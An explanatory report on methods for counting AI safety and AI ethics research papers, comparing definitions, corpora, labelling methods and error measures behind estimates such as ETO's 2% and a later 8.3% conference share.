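# Counting AI safety and AI ethics papers: methods, estimates and how far they can be trusted

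## What a paper count measures

Researchers usually estimate how much artificial intelligence (AI) research concerns safety or ethics by counting papers. They take a large set of publications, decide which papers belong to the topic, and report their share as a percentage. Loosely speaking, AI safety research aims to make AI systems work as people intend and to keep them from doing serious damage. AI ethics research deals with the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for.

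*Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), estimates that safety makes up about 2% of all AI research. A later count puts it at 8.3% of the papers that two leading machine learning conferences accepted in 2026. Both figures can be right because they count different things. ETO searched English-language research from every kind of outlet up to the end of 2023, while the later count covers only papers that passed competitive review at the two conferences, more than two years later. But ETO also used the looser definition of safety, which by itself should have produced the larger percentage. Some other difference between the counts, whether the choice of papers, the date or the way of recognising a safety paper, must more than offset this.

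### The parts of a count

Counting papers on a topic is a form of bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and of the data that describe them, such as abstracts, keywords and citations. Ninkov, Frank and Maggio (2021), in *Bibliometrics*, repeat an older comparison of bibliometrics to epidemiology, with papers in place of patients. Epidemiologists use records to learn how common a disease is and whether it is spreading, and researchers can use paper counts to learn the same about a topic. Ninkov and his co-authors state that this approach assumes the published literature captures what a field produces. For AI, that is only partly true. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, point out that conference proceedings leave out important work in journals, workshops, industry technical reports and preprints (papers that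 authors post online before peer review).

Any count needs a definition of the topic, and there is rarely an agreed one. Even in medical education, a much older field than AI safety, *Delineating the field of medical education* describes researchers making "fairly ad hoc" decisions about which publications to include. A count also needs a corpus, the body of papers to search, which might be the accepted papers of one conference or an index of millions of articles.

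The researchers then need a labelling method, since nobody can read tens of thousands of papers closely. A keyword count picks out papers whose title or abstract contains a term from a fixed list. A trained classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples which papers belong. In language-model labelling, a large language model follows written instructions to assign each paper a category based on its title and abstract.

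The share is the number of papers that received the label divided by the number of papers in the corpus. For a conference, the denominator is fairly easy to find because the organisers publish a list of accepted papers. A study of the whole scientific literature first has to decide which articles are about AI, and a broader definition makes the safety share smaller even if the number of safety papers stays the same.

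Dividing by the total number of papers accounts for growth in the field. The four big machine learning conferences described below published almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so a topic whose output tripled over those years grew at about the same rate as the conferences overall.

### How labels go wrong

In a hypothetical corpus of 100 papers, 10 are about safety. A labelling method correctly marks eight of these as safety papers and misses the other two. It also wrongly marks four papers that are not about safety, which brings its count to 12.

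| | Labelled safety | Not labelled safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really about safety | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| About something else | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

The true share is 10% and the measured share is 12%. Three further numbers describe how the method came to be wrong:

- **Precision** is the fraction of papers labelled safety that belong there: 8 of 12, or 67%.
- **Recall** is the fraction of papers that belong in the category that the method finds: 8 of 10, or 80%. Another name for it is the true positive rate.
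- **The false positive rate** is the fraction of papers outside the category that the method wrongly puts in it: 4 of 90, or about 4.4%.

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse, since both depend on the four wrongly labelled papers. Precision compares those papers with all the papers that received the label, while the false positive rate compares them with all the papers that should not have received it. Because the second group is much larger, the false positive rate can look negligible even when precision is poor.

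Accuracy, the fraction of all labels that are correct, is not much help here. The method in the example is 94% accurate, but a method that never applied the safety label would be 90% accurate. In its teaching material for developers, Google advises against using accuracy for categories this unbalanced, because when a class makes up 1% of the data, a model that always predicts "no" is 99% accurate and useless.

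Precision and recall also tend to trade off. Many classifiers give each paper a score and apply the label above some threshold. Raising the threshold usually removes false positives but misses more papers, and lowering it does the reverse. Keyword lists involve a similar trade-off, and a short list can miss many relevant papers. *Exploring Topics in Bibliometric Research Through Citation Networks and Semantic Analysis* reports that 61.5% of the articles in *Scientometrics*, a journal about measuring research, contain none of the words "bibliometrics", "informetrics" or "scientometrics" in their title, abstract or keywords. If every article in the journal belongs to the field, which is close to true, a search for the field's three names has a recall of 38.5% there.

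The two kinds of error can cancel out when estimating a share. If the method in the example had wrongly labelled two papers instead of four, it would have marked ten in all and given the right share, 10%, even though a fifth of its labels were wrong. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the individual labels are correct.

The errors can also distort a trend. Suppose that in an earlier year only 2 of the 100 papers were about safety, and that the method had the same recall and false positive rate. On average it would find 1.6 of the two safety papers and wrongly label about 4.4 of the other 98, for a measured share of about 6%. Between the two years the true share rose fivefold, from 2% to 10%, but the measured share only doubled, from about 6% to 12%. False positives inflate the measured share most when the topic is rare, so a method with a constant false positive rate will understate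 the growth of a fast-growing field.

### The safety and ethics communities

The AI safety community studies how highly capable AI systems might act against their designers' intentions, escape human control or help someone do great harm, and how to prevent this. Roytburg and Miller trace its origins to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that machines far more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave the field a technical agenda that included reward hacking, where a system scores well on its training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture, and scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. Researchers now also work on alignment (getting a system to pursue the intended goals), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control (limiting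 the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned). The field has been strongly influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. Its peer-reviewed work appears mainly at the large machine learning and language-processing conferences. But *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, co-authored with Serena Oduro) describes a community that grew up mostly outside universities, and much of its output never goes to a conference.

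The AI ethics community has tended to start from systems already in use. Silva traces its beginnings to studies that documented discrimination in face analysis, search and health care, including one that found a deployed medical algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care. Its researchers look for the source of a harm in the data, institution and history around a model as well as in the model itself, an approach they call "sociotechnical". They study bias in data and models (fairness), who should answer for a harmful decision (accountability), and how to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect (transparency). Their remedies include regulation and giving affected people a part in design, as well as engineering. They have their own conferences, FAccT and AIES, but also publish at general machine learning conferences, particularly on privacy and algorithms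 for fairness.

AI safety and AI ethics overlap. Roytburg and Miller pair transparency in ethics with interpretability in safety, since both deal with models whose inner workings are opaque, and they pair accountability in ethics with scalable oversight in safety. A paper on explaining a model's decisions could count towards either field, so anyone designing a count has to specify which.

### The conferences

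Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences rather than in journals, and they generally consider a reviewed conference paper equal to a journal article. Six conferences come up repeatedly in counts of safety and ethics research. The sizes below are Silva's counts of main-track papers, which exclude workshop papers, demos and papers in separate tracks.

| Conference | Full name | Papers, 2020 | Papers, 2025 |
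|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems | 1,898 | 5,286 |
| ICML | International Conference on Machine Learning | 1,084 | 3,330 |
| ICLR | International Conference on Learning Representations | 687 | 3,703 |
| AAAI | AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence | 1,610 | 3,182 |
| FAccT | ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency | 70 | 206 |
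| AIES | AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society | 68 | 238 |

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the leading general conferences in machine learning. AAAI, named after the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, covers AI more widely. NeurIPS, the largest of the three machine learning conferences, has separate tracks for position papers and for evaluations and datasets, as well as workshops and tutorials (NeurIPS, 2026). Whether a count includes these can matter for safety, because new topics often appear in workshops first. This year's NeurIPS opens on 6 December 2026, so counts for 2026 made before then lack the largest conference of the year.

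FAccT brings computer scientists together with lawyers, social scientists and humanities scholars. It is growing quickly. FAccT (2026) reports 325 accepted papers from a record 985 submissions, and 115 of the 325 list evaluation as their main focus. The conference's call for papers excludes work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns", which seems to exclude a fair amount of writing about future superintelligence. But it also invites papers on red teaming (attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses), value alignment and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety", so it would be a mistake to label every FAccT paper as ethics. FAccT also lets authors publish only an abstract in the proceedings, an option meant for lawyers and others who need to publish the full text in their own journals later.

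AIES began in 2018 as a small meeting alongside AAAI. Its programme chairs come from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy (AIES, 2025). In 2025 it accepted 238 of the 748 papers it sent out for review, according to AIES's *Program Guide* (2025). The guide's figures for earlier years do not always match Silva's. For 2023 the organisers report 68 accepted papers, while Silva counts 97, perhaps because the published proceedings include items that the organisers did not count.

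In 2025 the four general conferences published 15,501 main-track papers, and the two ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, published 444 between them. Adding the ethics conferences to a corpus of the other four would hardly change the total number of papers. But if most of the added papers counted as ethics, the ethics share could rise by more than two percentage points, which is a large change when the disputed shares are below 10%.

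### Who uses the counts

Research planners and funders want to know which topics have few people working on them and whether earlier spending produced anything. *Evaluating Research and Impact*, a bibliometric study of publicly funded HIV/AIDS trial networks in the United States, argues that publicly funded research has to account for its productivity and that publication data can supply part of the evidence. Policymakers can use the same data to compare countries or to judge whether safety work is keeping up with AI research as a whole. Journalists can convey the size of a field with one percentage, but the definition behind it seldom fits in the same sentence.

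The most contentious use of paper counts is in the argument over whether present harms or catastrophic risks get too little attention. Critics of the safety community say that unlikely future disasters draw finite talent, money and attention away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Defenders of the safety agenda reply that the stakes are not comparable. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, making the point that other issues stop mattering once everyone is extinct. A complaint in the other direction, the scoping argument, is that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

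Paper counts serve in this dispute as evidence of who is neglected. Silva uses one to argue that safety research has grown while racial harm remains outside its scope. ETO's 2% would be weak evidence for the opposite complaint, that catastrophic risk is neglected. It does not measure work on catastrophic risk, because ETO's definition includes a wide range of security and related concerns. A count alone also cannot show that one kind of research grows at the other's expense, as the distraction argument claims. Both shares can rise, or one can rise while the other stays the same, without any researcher or grant moving between them.

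Attaching value to publication numbers can also make them less reliable because, as Ninkov and his co-authors warn, it gives researchers an incentive to publish more, or in particular places. Inflating a count of AI safety papers might take less effort than that. An author who believes that funders or reviewers favour safety can add a sentence about it to an abstract, and most labelling methods use little else.

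## Deciding what counts as safety or ethics research

AI safety has no authoritative journal, and the leading research repositories have no single category for it, so ETO and other groups that wanted to count safety papers wrote their own definitions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that a field's boundaries also affect what its researchers read, whom they work with, and whom the public treats as experts.

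### Broad definitions of safety

ETO defines safety research as work that aims to make AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world use "with minimal adverse side effects". It reasons that a system can do well in the laboratory and still fail in use because it faces different data, different requirements or malicious inputs.

Developers rarely write down everything they do not want a system to do, so ETO assumes that nobody intends a system to do what a reasonable outsider would condemn. Under that assumption, a credit-scoring model that illegally discriminates by race is failing at its intended function, so research on bias counts as safety research. Side effects count only if they follow directly from what a deployed system does, which excludes an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government.

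The definition usually covers robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or hostile), explainability, undesired bias, alignment with human values, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It also covers testing under deployment conditions and practical measures such as training the people who use a system. It excludes research agendas, studies of AI research itself, theoretical arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean, and most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. An article arguing that utilitarianism is the best moral theory would probably not qualify, but one on getting AI systems to follow utilitarian values probably would. Public policy research is "less likely" to qualify because it usually deals with incentives for developers rather than with how to build or deploy a safe system.

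Some of these exclusions are awkward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might well fail the test, precisely because it is a research agenda.

ETO deliberately made the definition broad to cover many plausible ideas of safety, and it warns that readers who care mainly about longer-term risks may have a different body of research in mind. Its staff tested the wording on articles and revised it over several rounds. Even so, ETO's *Documentation* reports that when other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, the two sets of labels agreed on 75%. ETO had chosen the articles partly for their likely relevance to safety, so many of them must have been hard to classify. But disagreement on a quarter of the articles is still high for such a detailed definition.

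*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)*, a survey of 210 standard tests for AI systems, goes further and counts any effort to reduce AI-related harm as safety, including work on AI ethics and privacy. This definition suits a survey meant to be comprehensive, but it wouldn't work for comparing safety with ethics, since every ethics paper would also be a safety paper.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend much the same position on philosophical grounds, arguing that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. They think many safety researchers would accept this if asked, yet people in the field often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this unfortunate because it stops people from judging each project on its merits. Their argument is about what the term ought to mean, so counting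 the kind of research that people currently call safety would require a different definition.

### A narrow definition

Silva limits safety to research on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. This includes work on whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. Ethics covers harms to people and groups. A third class covers the reliability and explainability of narrow or deployed models, and everything else is general machine learning. Each paper goes into only one class. The count that puts safety at 8.3% of conference papers in 2026 uses almost the same four classes.

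Silva took the narrow definition from the field's own research agendas and from the safety frameworks of the companies that build the most capable models. These frameworks set out which risks oblige a company to act, and most of them leave out racial discrimination. Silva chose this definition because the study examines where research on racial harm ends up under the definition that now dominates, which a broader one would not have shown. The choice makes the results partly circular, because finding that research on race is mostly ethics proves little if bias in language models is ethics by definition. Silva acknowledges this and also uses measures that do not depend on the classes, such as the vocabulary used to describe racial harm in abstracts.

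The class for reliability exists because both fields lay claim to that work, and because Silva did not want general improvements in reliability to inflate the safety count. Readers who prefer a broader definition can add the class back to safety. Several topics still straddle the boundaries, and Silva has a rule for each:

| Topic | Safety | Ethics | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias in language models | Work that treats bias mainly as a safety problem of frontier models, such as red teaming | All other work | – |
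| Interpretability and explanation | General insight into how models represent things or reason, even in toy models | Explanations for the people a decision affects | After-the-fact explanation of narrow or deployed models |
| Privacy | Attacks that extract data from large language models | Privacy-preserving learning | – |
| Adversarial robustness | Language models and agents | – | Narrow vision models |

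Under this definition, whether adversarial robustness research counts as safety depends on the type of model as well as the research question. A study of hostile inputs to an image classifier is classed as reliability research, but much the same experiment on a language model is classed as safety research. Some of the apparent growth in safety research could therefore come from researchers who switched to language models while studying the same questions.

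### Paired definitions and responsible AI

Roytburg and Miller defined AI safety and AI ethics in order to measure how separate the two research communities are. They define AI safety research as work on the technical challenge of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved. It includes alignment, robustness, interpretability and the avoidance of catastrophic risks. They define AI ethics research as work on the societal, moral and philosophical implications of AI, including bias, accountability, transparency, privacy, governance and the moral status of AI systems.

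For example, they count a new method for making a language model produce less harmful content as safety research, but not work on protecting a system from traditional cybersecurity threats. They count an analysis of how hiring algorithms can perpetuate gender bias as ethics research, but not work that applies AI to an ethical problem in another field.

This pairing treats safety as technical and ethics as societal, which does not quite match the division between catastrophic and present harms. A proposal for a law against dangerous AI systems would probably count as ethics, because governance does, even if its author cared only about human extinction. The two fields' vocabularies also overlap. Roytburg and Miller list "AI transparency" as a safety term and "transparency" as an ethics term, so the same phrase could match both. They allow for this by labelling some papers as mixed.

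Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, avoids the division altogether. Its category is responsible AI, meaning the practices and governance mechanisms that keep AI systems safe, fair and beneficial and make them perform as intended. The report divides this into 14 dimensions, among them environmental sustainability and human oversight, and draws on policy documents such as the European Union's ethics guidelines and the risk framework of the US standards agency. But its count of papers covers only four topics:

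- privacy and data governance
- fairness and bias
- transparency and explainability
- security and safety

Stanford HAI describes its four categories as "not exhaustive". In practice, what counts depends largely on the keyword lists behind them, which do not always follow the boundaries that other groups draw. Stanford HAI lists "fraud detection" under security, although this usually means applying AI to a problem in another field, and ETO and Roytburg and Miller both exclude such work. It lists "machine unlearning", the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, under privacy, whereas Silva includes it with capability control in a group of safety topics. None of Stanford HAI's lists contains "alignment".

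### Topic, motive and community

These groups sort papers mainly by topic, which a second reader can check from the title and abstract without guessing the author's motives. But researchers study the same topic for different reasons. One may study robustness as a step towards controlling superhuman AI and another to build a better factory camera, and a count by topic treats their papers alike.

One bibliography tried to separate such cases by motive. It covered the safety of transformative AI, roughly AI that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and concentrated on research from 2016 to 2020. The compilers wanted to help donors assess safety organisations. They accepted a paper if concern about transformative AI had directly motivated it, and excluded it if someone would probably have written it anyway. A paper did not have to mention transformative AI, because some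 researchers work in places where colleagues would find that strange. The compilers generally excluded work on self-driving cars and included work on decision theory for very advanced AI.

For a donor, this is close to the right test because it picks out research that depends on people who worry about the problem, but it is very hard to apply. A machine learning researcher complained that the bibliography included DeepMind's papers on adversarial robustness but left out university papers on almost identical topics, some of which DeepMind had followed up on. The researcher suspected that a test of motive leads people to judge papers by the institution's reputation. The compilers agreed that this could happen, and said they would rather drop most of DeepMind's papers than add the others.

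The researcher had another objection, which seems to me the more serious of the two.

Under a strict test of motive, a safety topic can drop out of the count by becoming popular. One example is verification, which means proving mathematically that a neural network stays within set limits. If only a small safety organisation had worked on it, its papers would probably have qualified. But university researchers found promising methods and others joined in, so similar papers now look like work that would have happened anyway.

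Definitions by topic still depend partly on purpose. ETO's definition begins with research "focused on ensuring" something, and Silva's rule for bias depends on why the authors studied it. Both rely on the purpose stated in the abstract, which is easier to check than a motive but also easier to fake.

A field can also be a group of people. *Contextualization of topics (2017)* distinguishes between a field as a set of ideas, as a community of practice and as something that journals have institutionalised. *Bio-inspired Methods for Dynamic Network Analysis in Science Mapping (2011)* compares ways of defining a field to biologists' definitions of a species. Grouping papers by content is like grouping animals by appearance, tracing citations is like tracing descent, and looking at who writes papers together is like defining a species by which animals breed together. According to *Similarity network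 fusion for scholarly journals (2020)*, earlier work closely links delimiting fields to finding "invisible colleges", the informal networks through which researchers in a specialty know one another.

Defining safety research by the community that produces it is practical because the definition does not depend on vocabulary, which changes quickly, and organisations can supply lists of their own work. The bibliography on transformative AI relied heavily on such lists and aimed for near-complete coverage of only 17 organisations, so it was partly a count by community. But this method misses unaffiliated researchers, and it needs a further test for organisations such as OpenAI that also do a lot of other research. It has probably become less suitable as the topic has spread. In the count of 2026 conference papers, only about one in six safety papers had a detectable link to a known safety organisation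 or funder.

Roytburg and Miller find that most collaborations stay within either safety or ethics, which suggests that the two communities are real. But they identified the communities from the keywords in people's papers, so even this evidence depends on classifying work by topic.

### Main focus or any mention

A paper can mention safety without being about it. If any mention were enough, a paper on faster training would count as a safety paper just because its abstract says the method also makes models more robust.

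ETO counts a paper only if its main subject qualifies, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article is not enough. Roytburg and Miller instruct their language model to judge each paper by its core focus rather than its keywords. Silva has a model score how central the concern is to each paper, with 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal equal to the paper's others and 3 for the primary goal. Papers that score 1 are dropped. A paper that gave equal weight to efficiency and safety would stay in Silva's count, though ETO's annotators might reject it.

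Requiring safety to be a paper's main focus excludes papers that mention it only in passing, including those that do so because safety is fashionable. It also excludes some real safety work, such as pages of red teaming in a paper that is mainly about a new language model's abilities. Centrality is a matter of degree, so careful readers will disagree about it, and Silva calls this score the weakest label in the study.

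Anyone counting papers must also decide whether a paper can belong to more than one category. Stanford HAI allows this, which makes sense for a paper on both the privacy and the fairness of a system. It counts such a paper under each topic, so its topic counts add up to more than the number of papers.

### Six kinds of paper

The six cases below show how the definitions differ. Differential privacy adds a controlled amount of random noise to a computation so that its results reveal very little about any one person's data. Jailbreaks are prompts that bypass a language model's safeguards. "Undecided" means the definition supports more than one answer.

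| Main subject of the paper | ETO | Silva | Roytburg and Miller | Stanford HAI | Bibliography on transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a medical image classifier | Safety | Reliability | Safety | Transparency and explainability | Out |
| A vision model's robustness to noise | Safety | Reliability | Safety | Undecided | Undecided |
| Differential privacy | Out | Ethics | Ethics | Privacy and data governance | Out |
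| Gender bias in a language model | Safety | Ethics | Ethics | Fairness and bias | Out |
| Jailbreaks | Safety | Safety | Safety | Security and safety | Undecided |
| AI regulation | Undecided | Undecided | Ethics | Undecided | Undecided |

A few of the firm answers could change with the details. If the medical paper were about explaining a diagnosis to patients, it would count as ethics under Silva's rules. Roytburg and Miller's definition refers to "advanced" AI systems, so a strict reader might exclude both the medical classifier and the vision model, even though their list includes interpretability and robustness.

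Robustness to noise is one of Stanford HAI's 14 dimensions but has no keyword of its own, so a paper on it would be counted only if its abstract contained another listed term. After a complaint, the bibliography's compilers added one such paper, a well-known study of how well image classifiers perform on inputs with common corruptions. They considered it very borderline and expected to remove it at the next review.

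Jailbreaks are the only subject in the table that ETO, Silva, and Roytburg and Miller would all call safety. However, *AI Safety vs. AI Security (2025)* defines safety as avoiding unintended harm in settings without an adversary, which would make a deliberate attack on a model, such as a jailbreak, a security issue. Stanford HAI puts security and safety in one topic, so the distinction doesn't affect its total.

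Regulation is the hardest topic to classify. ETO includes interventions related to AI governance but is doubtful about including public policy. Silva lists "regulation and standards" among the ethics topics and "policy and governance" among the safety topics, so the classification presumably depends on which harm the law is meant to prevent. Stanford HAI devotes a layer of its framework to governance but has no keyword for regulation. The bibliography accepted policy research only if transformative AI was the reason for it.

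Researchers differ in how they label unclear papers by default. ETO tells its annotators to assume that an article does not qualify if its subject or its relevance to AI is unclear. Silva's first stage labels doubtful papers as safety or ethics so that a second stage can examine them more closely.

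## Choosing the papers to search and the total to divide by

Even with an agreed definition, the share depends on which papers the researchers search. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and counted 6,442 of them, or 6.3%, as safety or ethics research. More than half of the papers they searched came from conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, and only 4.1% of those NLP papers qualified. With every paper's label unchanged, leaving out the NLP papers would raise the share to 8.6%, and also leaving out the three specialist conferences on ethics and trustworthy machine learning would lower it to 5.9%.

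### The whole scholarly literature

The largest corpus in use is the Merged Academic Corpus, which ETO maintains with Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It holds records of more than 280 million scholarly articles from every discipline. The records come from two large open research indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar; the commercial database The Lens; the preprint server arXiv; and Papers with Code, a platform for machine learning articles. A corpus this wide includes work that conference counts leave out, such as a medical journal article on explaining a diagnostic model.

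Merging five sources creates duplicates, particularly in AI, where researchers often post a preprint and later publish the same paper at a conference. ETO's software treats two records as one article if they match on at least two of title, abstract, reference list and DOI (the permanent identifier publishers assign). A match on one of these is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also agree. Some duplicates must still get through, especially where records are incomplete. They distort the safety share only if safety papers are duplicated at a different rate from other AI papers.

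About 51% of the articles in the whole corpus have no abstract in any language, and 21% have no named author. These figures include old articles and fields far from AI, so the records for recent AI papers are probably more complete. Missing authors and affiliations have little effect on a worldwide safety share, but they can distort comparisons between countries or companies. ETO couldn't assign a country to 28% of the organisations in its data.

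The lack of Chinese-language papers is a more serious gap. Many Chinese publications appear only in journals that ETO's sources do not cover, and ETO has lost access to some that it used to have. Its safety estimate also leaves out articles published only in Chinese. Stanford HAI reports that China now publishes more AI papers than any other country, so the missing literature could be large. Including it might well lower the safety share, because in the English-language data Chinese authors are less prominent in safety than in AI as a whole. But the English-language articles cannot show whether the Chinese-language ones follow the same pattern.

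The corpus also changes over time. ETO warns that the most recent two years may be materially incomplete because its sources take time to add new publications. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that dropping Web of Science, a commercial index, removed roughly 7% of the publications. ETO checked that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields. In the same update, better data on authors' affiliations reduced some publication counts. Anyone comparing an older count with a newer one should first check that both used the same version of the corpus.

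### "All AI research" is an estimate too

ETO has to estimate the total number of AI papers because no list of them exists. It trained models on arXiv, where authors choose subject tags for their papers and editors revise them. ETO uses these models to identify articles about AI, computer vision, NLP or robotics from their English titles and abstracts, starting with articles from 2010. It counts all four groups as AI.

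The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has a stricter rule. It counts a paper as AI only if OpenAlex has tagged it with "AI" or "machine learning", so it excludes a computer vision paper with neither tag. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) uses the same rule and notes that a broader one would include more applied work. Because a stricter rule gives a smaller total to divide by, the OECD's should usually give a higher safety share than ETO's.

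Errors in identifying AI papers may matter less than this choice. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) includes a hand check of a method that looks for AI-related phrases. Of 100 papers that the method identified as AI, 17 were false positives, a precision of 83%. Of another 100 papers that arXiv files under AI subjects, it missed 12, a recall of 88%. For every 100 real AI papers, such a method would count about 106, made up of 88 real ones and 18 false positives. A true safety share of 2% would then come out as about 1.9%.

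The same check shows that the total depends much more on whether applied research is counted. Only 14 of the first 100 papers belonged to the core AI fields, while 69 applied AI to something else. Counting papers such as a biologist's study that classifies cells with a neural network could make the total several times larger. Few of these papers are likely to be about safety, so including them makes the safety share much smaller.

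CSET's totals are hard to reconcile. ETO reports about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023 and a safety share of about 2%. If the 2% applies to those six years, that implies about 2.25 million AI articles, or 375,000 a year. But Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which took its publication data from CSET, gives a world total of just over 240,000 for 2022, nearly triple the 2010 figure. Six years at the 2022 level would produce about 1.45 million articles, and 45,000 would be 3.1% of them.

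Rounding cannot explain the whole gap. Stanford HAI notes that CSET changed its method and data sources after supplying figures for an earlier edition, and a later change of the same kind might explain the rest. The gap means that "about 2%" is less precise than it looks, even if every safety label is right.

ETO counts an article as AI safety only if its models have tagged it as AI, so an AI safety article that the models miss is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. The models were trained on arXiv papers, and most AI papers there are technical, so they may be worse at recognising an article on AI in a law or philosophy journal.

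### Which conference papers to include

Researchers who use conference proceedings still have to decide which of a conference's papers to include. Silva and Roytburg and Miller studied many of the same conferences and made nearly opposite choices:

| | Silva | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 69,290 | 102,329 |
| Conferences | 10 | 12 |
| Workshop papers and demos | Excluded | Included if in the proceedings |
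| Findings of ACL | Excluded | Included |
| NLP papers as part of the corpus | 21% | 51% |
| 2025 | All ten conferences | NeurIPS and ICML missing |

Findings of ACL is a companion publication to the main NLP conferences for papers that reviewers considered sound but that were not accepted to the main programme. Findings and the workshops help explain why Roytburg and Miller include 52,604 NLP papers and Silva only 14,605.

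The difference is smaller at NeurIPS. For 2020 to 2024, Roytburg and Miller count 15,407 papers, and Silva counts 14,155 from the main track. Most of the extra 1,252 papers probably come from the separate datasets and benchmarks track, which Silva excludes. A new test of whether language models resist jailbreaks would fit in that track, so counting only the main track can leave out safety research.

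The rule also affects how much of a company's work is counted. Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026) lists more than 130 accepted papers, six position papers, four journal-track papers and participation in 27 workshops. A strict main-track count would include only the accepted papers.

Including workshops would pick up new topics earlier, but it would also bring in some weaker papers. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop received more than twice as many submissions for its ICML 2026 edition as for the one seven months before. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* reports that the organisers read some abstracts three times without working out what they claimed. They rejected the most clearly incoherent papers without review, but others still reached the reviewers. If AI tools make it easier to produce a plausible workshop paper, a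 rise in the number of workshop papers is weaker evidence that research is growing.

**Missing abstracts.** Silva drops papers without a usable abstract from the count. This removed only 54 papers, but 15 of them came from EAAMO, a small conference on equity and access in algorithms, and made up 12% of its papers. Roytburg and Miller keep such papers in the total. They could not find abstracts for 801 of their NeurIPS papers, about 5%, so a keyword search can recognise those only from their titles. Any relevant papers the search misses still count towards the total, which makes the measured share slightly too low.

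**Incomplete years.** NeurIPS and ICML published 43% of the 2025 papers in Silva's data, but Roytburg and Miller's data for that year includes neither conference. A fall in their number of safety papers in 2025 would be weak evidence of a real decline. The share of safety papers could also change, because the remaining conferences lean more towards NLP and ethics. Silva left out 2026 because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings.

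*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which puts safety at 8.3% in 2026, covers 55,794 papers published at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. It includes 2026 even though that year's NeurIPS is still to come. This is reasonable when calculating a share, since the three conferences have had similar proportions of safety papers.

**Rejected papers.** ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions, accepted 5,355 and rejected 8,408. Authors withdrew most of the others. If reviewers began to favour safety papers, these would make up a larger share of accepted papers even if researchers wrote no more of them. Checking for this requires comparing accepted papers with all submissions, which a corpus of only accepted papers doesn't allow.

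### Preprints and lists of safety papers

Preprints would fill many of these gaps, but Roytburg and Miller excluded arXiv because its papers have not passed peer review and because many later appear at a conference and would be counted twice. They also argue that finding all the relevant preprints would require following links between papers, which they wanted to avoid in a study of how researchers are linked.

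*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* used the method they avoided. It started with about 350 safety papers that Anthropic's Claude models had found, then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently identified as safety research. The database now has close to 4,000 papers, but its coverage depends on the starting list and on citations. It had nothing from Distill, an online journal known for interpretability research, until a reader pointed this out.

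Another way to build such a list is to start from organisations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extended an existing safety corpus with papers from 35 labs and from selected individual authors. Its list of organisations includes Redwood Research and METR, which specialise in AI safety, but also Meta and Google Research, whose papers still need sorting by topic.

Lists like these are useful for finding papers, but we can't use them to calculate safety's share of AI research. They include only safety papers, so there is no total number of AI papers to divide by.

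### Companies and universities

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), an early study of company research, had the same limitation. It found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published between January 2022 and July 2024, of which 31 were about improving the use of human feedback in training. The study could therefore show which safety topics the companies preferred, but not how much of their research was about safety. The count was also fairly fragile, since an error in the code had excluded some papers from the original version.

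Delaney and his co-authors counted a paper as a company's if the company published it on its website or if its first author worked there. This choice matters because companies and universities write many papers together. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts 42 safety papers led by Google DeepMind, but 107 with at least one Google DeepMind author. OpenAI has at least one author on 74 papers and Anthropic on 51. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, led the most papers, with 48, although the rule for leading a paper was looser for non-corporate organisations. None of these figures shows what share of a company's research is about safety, because the count leaves out each company's other papers.

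For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected a total of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. Their category ranges from alignment to privacy, policy and performance testing.

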